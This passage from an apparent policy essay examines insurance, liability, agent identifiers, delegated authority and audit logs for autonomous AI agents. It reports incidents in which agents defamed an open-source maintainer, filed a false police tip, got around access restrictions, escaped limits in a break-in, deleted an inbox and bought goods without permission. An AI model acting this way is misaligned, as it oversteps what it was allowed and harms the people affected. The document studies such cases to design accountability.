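Until 2026, the DMV could formally sanction a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. In August 2023, after cars run by Waymo's rival Cruise had blocked emergency vehicles and collided with a fire engine, officials had to get Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. That October, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise lost its driverless permits after claims that it had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. It never regained them, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service.

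The April 2026 regulations gave the DMV milder options. It can now reduce a fleet's size, hours or area, exclude a type of road, or require a test driver in the car under certain conditions. On 11 November 2026, it excluded Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had apparently tried to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Waymo's cars had already driven into construction zones in May, and later restrictions and corrections had not solved the problem.

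Waymo replied that the Burlingame incident involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also paused driverless freeway rides in other states, which the order did not require. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

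The order came while Waymo's overall safety record was very good. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) over 271 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026 than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. For serious injuries, the reduction was 95%. These figures count every crash, whoever was at fault. A separate study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. It also found that the federal system for monitoring such cars needs improvement.

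The cars' average over 271 million miles can be excellent even if they keep making a dangerous mistake in one setting, such as roadworks. A good record at city junctions does little to protect road workers. The same figures also imply that Waymo's cars were involved in about 185 crashes with injuries.

The DMV withdrew Waymo's permission to operate without a human in the car on freeways but not on city streets, though it could have required a test driver in every car. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

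The order is a limit on autonomy, but the DMV imposed it because of danger. Waymo was as answerable on the freeway as it is in the city, and the DMV did not suggest otherwise. Because the DMV already knew which firm ran the cars and had issued its permits, it could act within days, before anyone was hurt and without a lawsuit.

### What a purchasing agent lacks

Five conditions make these arrangements possible. The hotel's agent meets few of them.

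| Condition | Driverless car | The hotel's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The firm needs permission before the car may drive itself | The hotel needs no permission |
| Bounded domain | The permission covers particular roads and conditions | The hotel may set limits, but nobody requires it to |
| Visible identifier | A number plate | Perhaps a hotel email address, perhaps an anonymous account |
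| Solvent insurance | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Power to suspend | A regulator can withdraw all or part of the permission | The hotel can switch the agent off, but no regulator has a permit to withdraw |

A licence for every software agent would be very hard to enforce. Police can see that a car has no driver, but an unlicensed agent looks like any other customer to a wholesaler. Licences are more realistic in trades that already have them, such as banking, where a regulator can treat an agent's actions as the bank's own conduct. List's proposal to require a responsible party only in high-stakes settings would also keep the number of licences manageable.

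Private businesses could supply some of the missing conditions for ordinary purchasing. For example, the wholesalers could run a shared ordering platform that admitted only agents whose owners had registered and paid a deposit. The platform could allow these agents to ask for prices and place orders but not to send messages about other businesses. It could suspend an agent that misbehaved, or withdraw only its right to cancel orders, much as the DMV withdrew only permission to drive on freeways. But the hotel's agent could still email the wholesalers directly unless they refused to deal with it outside the platform.

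The domain is the hardest condition to copy. A road has lanes, signals and a detailed code of conduct, and regulators can compare a car with human drivers mile by mile. California also requires an ordinary car to complete 50,000 test miles with a driver before its maker can apply to run it without one. Bargaining has no agreed code or test comparable to these. Limiting an agent's tools does not rule out surprises either, because the scheme with the cancelled orders used only the ordinary power to place and cancel orders. Waymo's trouble also arose on roads where its cars were allowed to drive, after workers closed some lanes.

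Identifiers are easier to supply, and several technical proposals would give agents something like a number plate. Insurance is available in principle, but insurers need to know how often accidents happen and how much they cost. Motor insurers have long records of both, whereas businesses have only recently begun to let agents buy things unsupervised.

How easily anyone could suspend an agent depends on where its model runs. If the hotel rents the model from a developer, the developer can cut off access for one hotel or all of them within minutes. If the hotel has downloaded the model onto its own computers, a regulator would need legal power to order the hotel to stop using it, and would have to rely on the hotel to obey.

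## Insurance and harms larger than the firm behind the agent

British law requires a driverless car's insurer to pay victims first and dispute any fault in the software later. No such rule covers software agents, so their victims depend on what the firm behind the agent owns and on any insurance it has chosen to buy. The hotel can probably pay for the wasted milk, but other agents could do far more damage than their deployers could pay for.

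### A company with too little to lose

Suppose a small company uses agents to balance supply and demand on a regional electricity network. It has $10 million in assets, and each year there is a 1% chance that its agents will cause a blackout that does $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million a year. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a year. Other people bear the remaining 99% of the expected harm, even if a court awards them full damages.

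Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay everything a court would order it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this distorts decisions about whether to run the agents and how much to spend on safety. If the agents earn $1 million a year, the company expects to gain $900,000, while the company and its potential victims together expect to lose $9 million. If extra testing would halve the risk, it would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year but save the company only $50,000, so the company would spend no more than $50,000 on it.

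Those figures assume strict liability. A negligence rule works slightly better, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court regarded the testing as reasonable care, testing would save the company its whole expected loss of $100,000, which is still only 2% of what the testing is worth. The hotel in the earlier example had enough reason to supervise its agent only if it expected to pay for more than 91% of the harm, whereas the electricity company expects to pay for 1%.

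The company has little reason to buy insurance either. An insurer that broke even would charge $10 million for full coverage, and 99% of that premium would pay for harm that the victims would otherwise bear. Shavell finds that firms with few assets may rationally go without insurance even if they dislike risk.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could require the company to insure itself for the full $1 billion. The testing would then cut its premium from $10 million to $5 million, so the company would pay for the testing if it cost less than $5 million. The company would also stop running agents that earned only $1 million. The law would give it the right incentives in both cases without anyone having to decide how autonomous the agents may be.

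This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has done the testing. If it cannot, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the company gains nothing by being careful. Compulsory insurance could then make the agents more dangerous. Without insurance, the company would have spent up to $50,000 to protect its own assets, but with full cover those assets are no longer at risk, and in Shavell's model it takes no care at all. The premium would still discourage it from running agents that bring it little benefit.

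Shavell observes that insurers can check whether a client has installed a safety device more easily than they can check how the client behaves. The hotel's insurer could confirm that the filter was on, but not that the night clerk read each email before approving it. The insurer would do better to test the agent and base the premium on how often it made false statements. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly estimates losses from an agent's observed behaviour, where it works and what its customers stand to lose.

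Full cover also has a drawback, because the $10 million premium would take everything the company owns. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that requiring full cover can exclude people whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks, for example because they would earn the money only after the premium was due. The best requirement may therefore be less than full cover. If the law required $100 million of cover, the premium would be $1 million and testing would reduce it by $500,000, which is ten times the company's incentive to test without insurance.

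A legislature could instead allow only firms with a minimum amount of assets to enter the market. This would not weaken anyone's incentive to be careful, but it would keep out small firms that could pay for the expected harm of their work but not for the worst accident.

### What insurers need in order to set a price

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists conditions that make a risk insurable. Three of them are that insurers can estimate how likely and how large losses will be, that losses are largely independent of each other, and that the largest possible loss has a limit. Agents make all three harder to satisfy.

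Data on past losses is scarce and goes out of date quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, while insurers usually write policies for a year. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents and so has a commercial interest in the subject. AIUC found that incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

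They also find that the worst incidents are getting more expensive. A chatbot's mistake about bereavement fares cost Air Canada a few hundred dollars. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company, is suing for at least $110 million over false claims it says Google's AI search summaries made about it. An insurer that charged less because accidents had become rarer could lose money on the few that remained.

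An insurer may learn little from an accident, even after it happens. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article by the actuary Li in the Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine, describes an OpenClaw agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. Li identifies sparse records and agents' inconsistent behaviour as the central difficulty in pricing insurance.

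The need for independent losses is a bigger obstacle. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hotels, each with a 1% chance per year of a €1 million claim. It expects to pay €10 million a year. If the hotels' accidents are independent, claims will exceed €20 million in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the hotels use the same model, and the only danger is a flaw that would affect every agent at once, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer now needs access to €1 billion instead of €20 million. It has to pay for that capital and will pass the cost on to the hotels.

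This worry is realistic because, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. A single software update can therefore change the judgement of agents at many competing firms overnight. Human employees also make mistakes, but their judgement does not change all at once across a firm and its competitors.

An insurer can cap what it pays any one customer, but that does little to limit its total losses if thousands of customers can reach the cap at the same time. Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's results more predictable, but here it could increase the potential losses faster than the premiums that cover them.

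### Exclusions and agent cover in 2026

Most American businesses that buy general liability insurance have a policy based on standard forms from Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO). Since January 2026, ISO has offered insurers three optional forms that remove cover for generative AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) sets out their wording.

| Form | What it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
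|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" |
| CG 40 48 | Only "personal and advertising injury" |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" normally includes false statements that damage another business, so this part of an American hotel's policy is the most likely to cover the dairy's claim. An insurer could remove that cover with either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48. The insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even if AI was only one of several causes.

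The forms do not mention autonomy. CG 35 08, ISO's *Exclusion – Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), defines generative AI as a machine-learning model that can "create content or responses", such as text, images or code. This definition includes both a chatbot that drafts a leaflet for an employee to check and a model that writes an email nobody reviews.

It is not yet clear how many insurers will use the forms. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them, but Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional errors.

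Until insurers add such exclusions, ordinary policies may cover agents by default, because their writers did not have AI in mind. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is "silent" in this way. If they are right, most insurers charge a business the same premium whether or not anyone supervises its agent.

A few insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Leung and colleagues compare 26 products, existing types of policy and exclusions. Since 2018 the German company Munich Re has insured guarantees that an AI system will perform as promised. Armilla, which sells policies on behalf of other insurers, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC advertises cover of up to $50 million, tied to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's independent auditors would try to make an agent fail, invent facts, leak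 data or act dangerously, and that the price would reflect how safe the agent was. Shavell's argument depends on this kind of observation, though AIUC gains from convincing buyers that its tests work.

These limits would cover the dairy's losses many times over, but $50 million is 5% of the damage from the electricity company's blackout. Leung and colleagues based their comparison on insurers' public statements, not on what insurers have paid or would pay. They found no product that covers the failure of one model across many insurers' customers. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, at least for now, losses from failures at the companies that supply the models. If the hotel's agent lied because of a flaw in its model, that exclusion could remove the cover the hotel most needed.

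The available figures on losses are mostly counts of disputes. Insurance Journal cites a Gallagher study which found that AI-related lawsuits rose 137% from 2024 to 2025, but many of them concerned patents, copyright or personal data. In another Gallagher survey, which Rosanes reports, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had suffered losses linked to AI. An insurer could not price the hotel's policy from either figure. A low number of claims so far would not be very reassuring, because losses still lag behind the growth in risk, according to Allianz's *AI Risk*.

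### The nuclear precedent

*Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. For catastrophes, the most detailed model comes from nuclear power, where one accident can also do more damage than the operator could pay for.

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry has to pay for a nuclear accident. Each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute to a second fund. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress would decide how to handle any costs beyond that. The Paris Convention, which many European countries have joined, and its supplementary agreement create a similar system. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists its layers as at least €700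 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from member states jointly.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes comparable rules for accidents in which an advanced AI model causes a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, even if it had been careful, and would have to carry insurance. Its liability would be capped well above what it could pay from its own assets. If the electricity company's agents caused such an accident, the victims would claim from the model's developer, so it would not matter that the company had only $10 million. Trout envisages the government covering losses too large for any insurer.

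Trout argues for compulsory insurance partly because the developers most willing to race ahead are probably those that most underestimate the danger. A premium would make them pay for the risk as an insurer estimates it. Trout also expects insurers to inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, as they have done in the nuclear industry. American nuclear operators that belong to a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, must also join an industry body that inspects their plants. That body once helped get an operator's chief executive dismissed by showing the company's board warnings that managers had ignored.

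The later article *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) responds to the scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that make developers safer. Trout, who had by then joined AIUC, points out that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. Trout also argues that even a crude premium based on a developer's size and scale of deployment would slow a reckless race, because growth would cost more. This agrees with Shavell's finding that insurance can discourage excessive activity even when it doesn't lead the insured to take more care.

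Critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten. Insurers probably deserve some of the credit, but government regulators also tightened their rules after the Three Mile Island accident, so it is unclear what insurance would have achieved alone. Nuclear insurers also have an easier job in some respects, because they cover a small number of licensed plants that they can visit, whereas an AI model can change within months and thousands of firms can put it to new uses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes about what counts as an insurable "AI incident".

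A cap on liability also leaves someone else to bear the losses above it. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than ¥20 trillion, many times what either the American or the European arrangement would provide. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a developer can pay, and at a lower level. This is a good reply as far as victims are concerned, since they would receive more than they do now. But if the developer paid nothing for government cover above the cap, it would have no financial reason to prevent those losses. The government would have to charge for the cover or impose its own safety rules.

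Insurance can also make it harder for victims to get an explanation. Trout (2026) acknowledges that cyber insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who prevented outside investigators from sharing their findings with the insured company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. An insurer that handled the dairy's claim this way might pay promptly and still keep both the dairy and the hotel from learning why the agent had lied. Trout recommends laws that require disclosure and assign liability clearly, so that insurers have less to gain from silence.

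Trout (2026) reports that AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough insurance. Trout prefers a mutual through which the developers would insure and inspect one another. If they did not form one, the government could require insurance and force insurers to offer it through a shared company. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion and almost none for larger ones.

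### Making near misses expensive

Compulsory insurance does little to address a harm too large for anyone to insure. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, and colleagues therefore recommend expanding punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation, to address such catastrophic risks. Weil also developed this proposal in separate work in 2024. A developer would pay for the catastrophe it risked when a smaller accident shows that it took that risk.

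Suppose a developer's agents have a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 million of damage. They also have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a similar accident that gets out of control and does $1 trillion of damage. No court could collect $1 trillion afterwards. But the smaller accident is 1,000 times as likely, so a court could add $1 billion, a thousandth of $1 trillion, to the compensation each time the smaller accident happened. The developer would expect to pay an extra $10 million a year, which equals the expected annual harm from the larger accident.

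The break-in at Hugging Face might qualify for such damages, because OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions and could have done more harm than they did. But a court would have to estimate how much more harm was possible and how likely it was. In the example, the punitive damages would fall from $1 billion to $100 million if an expert put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000. The court would have no past catastrophe to help it decide which estimate was better.

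Existing American law is also an obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. The award in the example is 100 times the compensation. Many developers could not pay it without insurance, and some states do not allow insurance for punitive damages.

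Developers facing such awards would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. To encourage pilots to report dangerous incidents, NASA runs a confidential reporting system, and Trout and colleagues want something similar for AI. A legislature that adopted Weil's proposal would need heavy penalties for concealment, like those in Britain's law on driverless cars. Even then, the proposal would do nothing if a catastrophe came before any smaller accident.

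### Whether insurers would set the ceiling

If insurers refused to cover agents above some degree of autonomy, they might limit autonomy without legislation. Electrical safety offers a rough precedent. In 1894 insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new fire hazards of electricity. Its mark of approval became a test of whether equipment was insurable, and lawmakers later adopted it. Insurers could similarly refuse to cover an agent that can spend without limit or that nobody can switch off.

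The market in 2026 offers little sign of a ceiling on autonomy. ISO's exclusions depend on whether generative AI was involved, not on whether anyone was watching it. Insurers' greatest worry, that one flaw will affect thousands of customers, has more to do with how many customers share a model than with how freely each agent acts. An insurer might refuse to cover another hotel whose agent uses the most popular model, even if a clerk approves every email, and accept a fully unsupervised agent that uses a different one. Anat Lior, a law professor who advises an insurer, also doubts that AI will go through a long period of exclusions as cyber risk did, because businesses use AI for so many purposes, as Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*

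Insurers who can measure the danger are more likely to charge more than to refuse coverage. If the premium matched the expected harm with and without supervision, the hotel would have the same incentive to supervise its agent as it would under full liability. The insurer would not need a view on how autonomous an agent should be.

A refusal would also bind only firms that need insurance. Some need it because a law, a lender or a customer requires it, but others could run their agents without it. Trout (2026) notes that companies as large as Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through subsidiaries. A small hotel might therefore have to keep its night clerk while an international chain ran the same agent unsupervised, whereas a legal cap would apply to both.

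Legislators would also have to debate a legal cap in public and could base it on any harm they thought important. Insurers, by contrast, consider the claims they might have to pay, so they would have no financial reason to worry about the scheme with the cancelled orders if the dairy had no legal claim over it. They can also change their minds quickly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they withdrew so much terrorism cover that major construction projects stopped until the government intervened.

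If a law forbids uninsured agents and no insurer will cover a particular agent, that agent is prohibited. Its firm could still get it allowed without a change in the law, by producing better evidence of safety, finding a more willing insurer or joining a mutual. Compulsory insurance is therefore a condition on autonomy, though for some agents nobody may be able to meet it. Before requiring insurance, legislators should decide whether they would accept that result or have the state insure those agents.

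### Harms that leave nobody to compensate

After a fatal accident, a firm cannot make up for the death with money, but it can still support the victim's family, explain what happened and change its practices. These remedies require survivors and working courts and institutions. Some experts warn that advanced AI could escape human control and cause human extinction, in which case nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Trout and colleagues, who are otherwise optimistic about insurance, accept that "no institution can insure extinction risks".

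They suggest that insurance against smaller disasters with similar causes might still help to control such risks. Weil's punitive damages have the same purpose. Both could give developers a reason to take precautions, but if those failed, nobody could compensate for the harm.

The reworded premise 1 requires that someone be able to explain a harm, repair it and pay for it. Extinction therefore cannot meet this requirement, even if a human approves every step, because neither the supervisor nor an insurer would be left to answer for it. The case for forbidding an activity that carries such a risk rests on the danger, whether or not the system is supervised. Autonomy matters to that case only to the extent that it makes the catastrophe more likely.

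## Identity and records that lead back from an agent to a person

A court can order a firm to pay for a harm only if somebody knows which firm it is. If the false email had come from an anonymous account, the dairy would have the same claim but would not know whom to sue.

### An attack on a matplotlib volunteer

Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the free charting library matplotlib, was in roughly this position in February 2026. According to Willison (2026), an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small, clearly AI-generated change to the library's code, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent running the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him. This is the incident in which Nguyen and colleagues could see the agent but not its operator.

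The operator got in touch in mid-February but remained anonymous, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh describes the message in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog. The operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no company saw everything it did. The operator gave it short instructions such as "you respond, dont ask me", and a file describing its personality included an instruction not to stand down. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it in advance, but did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post.

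Shambaugh could not check most of this, because the only independent records covered the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it and there was no agent. An operator who ordered the post would be to blame for a deliberate attack, while one who did not would be to blame for carelessly letting a combative agent publish without supervision. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. The operator had not answered to anyone under their own name by the time the account went quiet.

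### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In a Philadelphia case, the firm behind the agent was easy to identify, but the firm took more than two months to notice what the agent had done. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that at 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

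The model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The model's tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

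Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other incidents, including some in which Claude got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact and said it had notified every government agency involved.

If the form had carried a label identifying the sender as an Anthropic model, the police could have called the company the next morning, but only if they had found the form in their spam folder. Anthropic could have recognised its own model without a label by checking sooner what the model had been doing.

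### How an agent identifier works

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests giving each agent a unique identifier that links its actions to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed design. Its identifier refers to an instance, which is one run of an AI system for one user, such as a single chat session. Two hotels that use the same model run different instances, and one instance may misbehave while the other does not.

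The company that hosts the agent issues the ID. When the hotel starts its purchasing agent, the host generates a string with one part for the AI system and another for this instance. The host attaches documentation of the system, a list of known incidents involving it, and the IDs of any agents that created this instance or that this instance creates. If someone reloads a saved session, the agent keeps its ID, because its past behaviour is still relevant. If someone retrains the model on new data, the system's part of the ID changes.

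The agent then sends its ID with every request. Before relying on it, a wholesaler's software has to rule out three kinds of fraud:

- Someone may have altered the ID on its way to the wholesaler. An encrypted connection prevents this.
- Someone may have invented the ID and attributed it to a reputable host. To prevent this, the host adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.
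- Someone may have copied a genuine ID onto another agent's message. To prevent this, the host ties the ID cryptographically to the particular message.

Even then, the wholesaler has to trust the host, because a signature proves who wrote the attached information but not that it is correct. Chan and colleagues note, for example, that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its published documentation of the model.

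A wholesaler can already block a misbehaving agent by cancelling its login, but that does not warn anyone else. If the agent has a shared ID, the wholesaler can block the ID and report it to the host, which can then see that complaints from five wholesalers concern the same agent and shut it down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares these IDs to the numbers an operating system gives its running programs so that it can restrict one program without stopping the others.

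The ID could lead back to the hotel without containing its name. Chan and colleagues would attach a user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as work on critical infrastructure. The dairy could get the ID from a wholesaler that had received the false email, then ask the host, through a court if necessary, which customer the ID belonged to. Links between agents also help trace a user. In one hypothetical case from Chan and colleagues, an agent directs several sub-agents, perhaps hosted by different companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might be able to do this with internet addresses alone, in which case the IDs would only save them time.

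### How a person signs over limited authority

An identifier shows which agent is acting, but not what its user has allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that users create a digital authorisation for their agent, much as they might let a calendar app read their appointments. Other parties could then check that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human, and that this person has permitted what it is trying to do. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), such proposals extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many app permissions and logins.

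The hotel manager might sign a grant that lets the agent spend up to €500 per order on dairy products until the end of the month. The agent would attach the grant to each order. The wholesaler's software would check the manager's signature, the expiry date and the spending limit, and confirm that the manager had not withdrawn the grant. If any check failed, the software would reject the order.

The agent may also pass part of its authority to a sub-agent, for instance to buy only milk and for no more than €200. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes credentials whose permissions nobody further down the chain can widen. However, an AI model may choose how much authority to pass on, and it could choose badly. Withdrawing authority is harder when several users share an agent. In the VERA system, a shared sub-agent keeps its access as long as one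 independent chain of authority remains valid. If two hotels use the same sub-agent and one withdraws its authority, the sub-agent can continue to work for the other.

A grant makes it hard for the hotel to deny that the agent was its own, but it may also let the hotel argue that anything outside the grant was unauthorised. The grant restricts kinds of action, and many harmful actions, such as the lie about the dairy, are of a permitted kind. Another system in the survey, Bounded Agents, keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. It could stop an agent from cancelling its fifth order of the night, but only if somebody had thought to prohibit that.

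### Payment networks and the AI AGENT Act

Payment companies have done the most to put these ideas into practice. *Provable Authority* describes three systems that had emerged by October 2026. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the contents of one transaction, and returns a receipt. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, standardises how agents check out. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants verify which agent they are dealing with.

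A signed mandate could have helped when an agent bought a shirt after its user had told it only to look. The user would not have signed a mandate for the purchase, so the retailer could have refused it. But when many transactions run at once, someone may use the same mandate twice. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving the money against the user's overall limit and then issuing a credential that works only once. This would prevent two of the hotel's agents from both spending the last €500 of its budget.

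Schemes for identifying agents are less developed outside payments. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025) described them as still in their early stages and said it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale. It mentioned cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering as challenges.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would give agent identity a legal basis in the United States and let people use agents of their choice on large online platforms. He introduced it on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) says the bill would create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop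 technical standards.

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, would apply to platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. Providers of agents would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the platforms' special interfaces, and the FTC could remove a provider whose agents broke the rules. Agents would have to keep real-time records of their actions. They could pass their authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific and revocable permission, and that agent would have the same duties.

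NIST would have 180 days to identify open protocols that let online services work with agents, or to publish model standards if none existed. These would cover limited and revocable grants of authority, immediate notice when a grant is withdrawn, verification of an agent's identity and registration, and auditable records. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) suggests that NIST could draw on work by standards bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force.

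The draft protects an agent's user much better than it protects third parties. The agent must avoid foreseeable harm to the user and must show its records to the user on request, unless the user has told it to delete them. Users, platforms and agents can file complaints with the FTC, but the draft does not give that right to a business like the dairy. A regional wholesaler would be far too small to count as a large platform. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the draft does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority.

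### One order through four agents

That question becomes harder when agents work in chains. Suppose the hotel's manager authorises buying only fresh milk. The order passes through four agents, and 400 litres of long-life milk arrive. The hotel has paid €400, cannot return the milk, and resells it for €150, losing €250.

| Agent | Who runs it | What it sends on | What its record must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
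| The hotel's agent | The hotel | "400 litres of fresh milk for Friday, up to €500" | The manager's signed grant and the instruction to the sub-agent |
| The sub-agent | A firm that sells price searches | "400 litres of milk for Friday, up to €500" | The instruction it received and the request it sent |
| The marketplace's agent | An online marketplace | The same request, with "substitutes accepted" added | The request it received, the offers it compared, and the source of anything it added |
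| The seller's agent | A wholesaler | Confirmation of 400 litres of long-life milk, with no returns | The order it received, the terms it disclosed, and what the wholesaler shipped |

Every record must also identify the agent and the firm behind it, give the time, and refer to the message that prompted the action. The sender has to sign each message and the recipient has to acknowledge it. Otherwise the marketplace could deny having received the request in that form, or the search firm could later claim that it had asked for fresh milk.

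With all four records, the hotel can see that the sub-agent dropped the word "fresh" and that the marketplace's agent offered to accept substitutes without being asked. The seller shipped what the order allowed. Without the sub-agent's and the marketplace's records, the hotel would know only that it had asked for fresh milk and received something else.

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) describe a system they built to produce and analyse records of this sort. They designed it for fleets of robots commanded by AI models, but it works on messages between agents of any kind. Each message is signed and states its author, its content, the earlier messages it responds to and the change it is meant to bring about. The system periodically publishes a short code calculated from all the messages in a batch. If anyone later alters or removes one of those messages, the code no longer matches.

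After an accident, the system discards commands with no causal path to the outcome. It then reruns the events, removing each remaining cause in turn, to check whether the harm would still have occurred. Its verdict follows the structure of a negligence claim, so an agent may have broken a rule without affecting the outcome.

More common methods have a language model read the logs and identify who was responsible. On one earlier benchmark, the best of these identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Du and Chen report that their system cut the error in assigning responsibility to roughly a third when teams of AI agents solved mathematics problems. They also wrote a benchmark of accident scenarios based on public records of robot accidents. Their system found exactly the responsibility they had planted and assigned no blame when nobody was at fault,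 whereas the language models always blamed someone. However, a real dispute has no planted answer, and the parties may disagree about which duties applied.

### Turning the records into shares of the loss

Exact reruns require models and software that behave identically each time. With hosted commercial models, investigators have to rerun the events many times and compare how often each outcome occurs. Suppose they rerun the milk order 100 times with the messages unchanged, and long-life milk arrives in 90 of the runs. The number falls to 10 if they remove "substitutes accepted", but only to 80 if they keep that phrase and restore the word "fresh".

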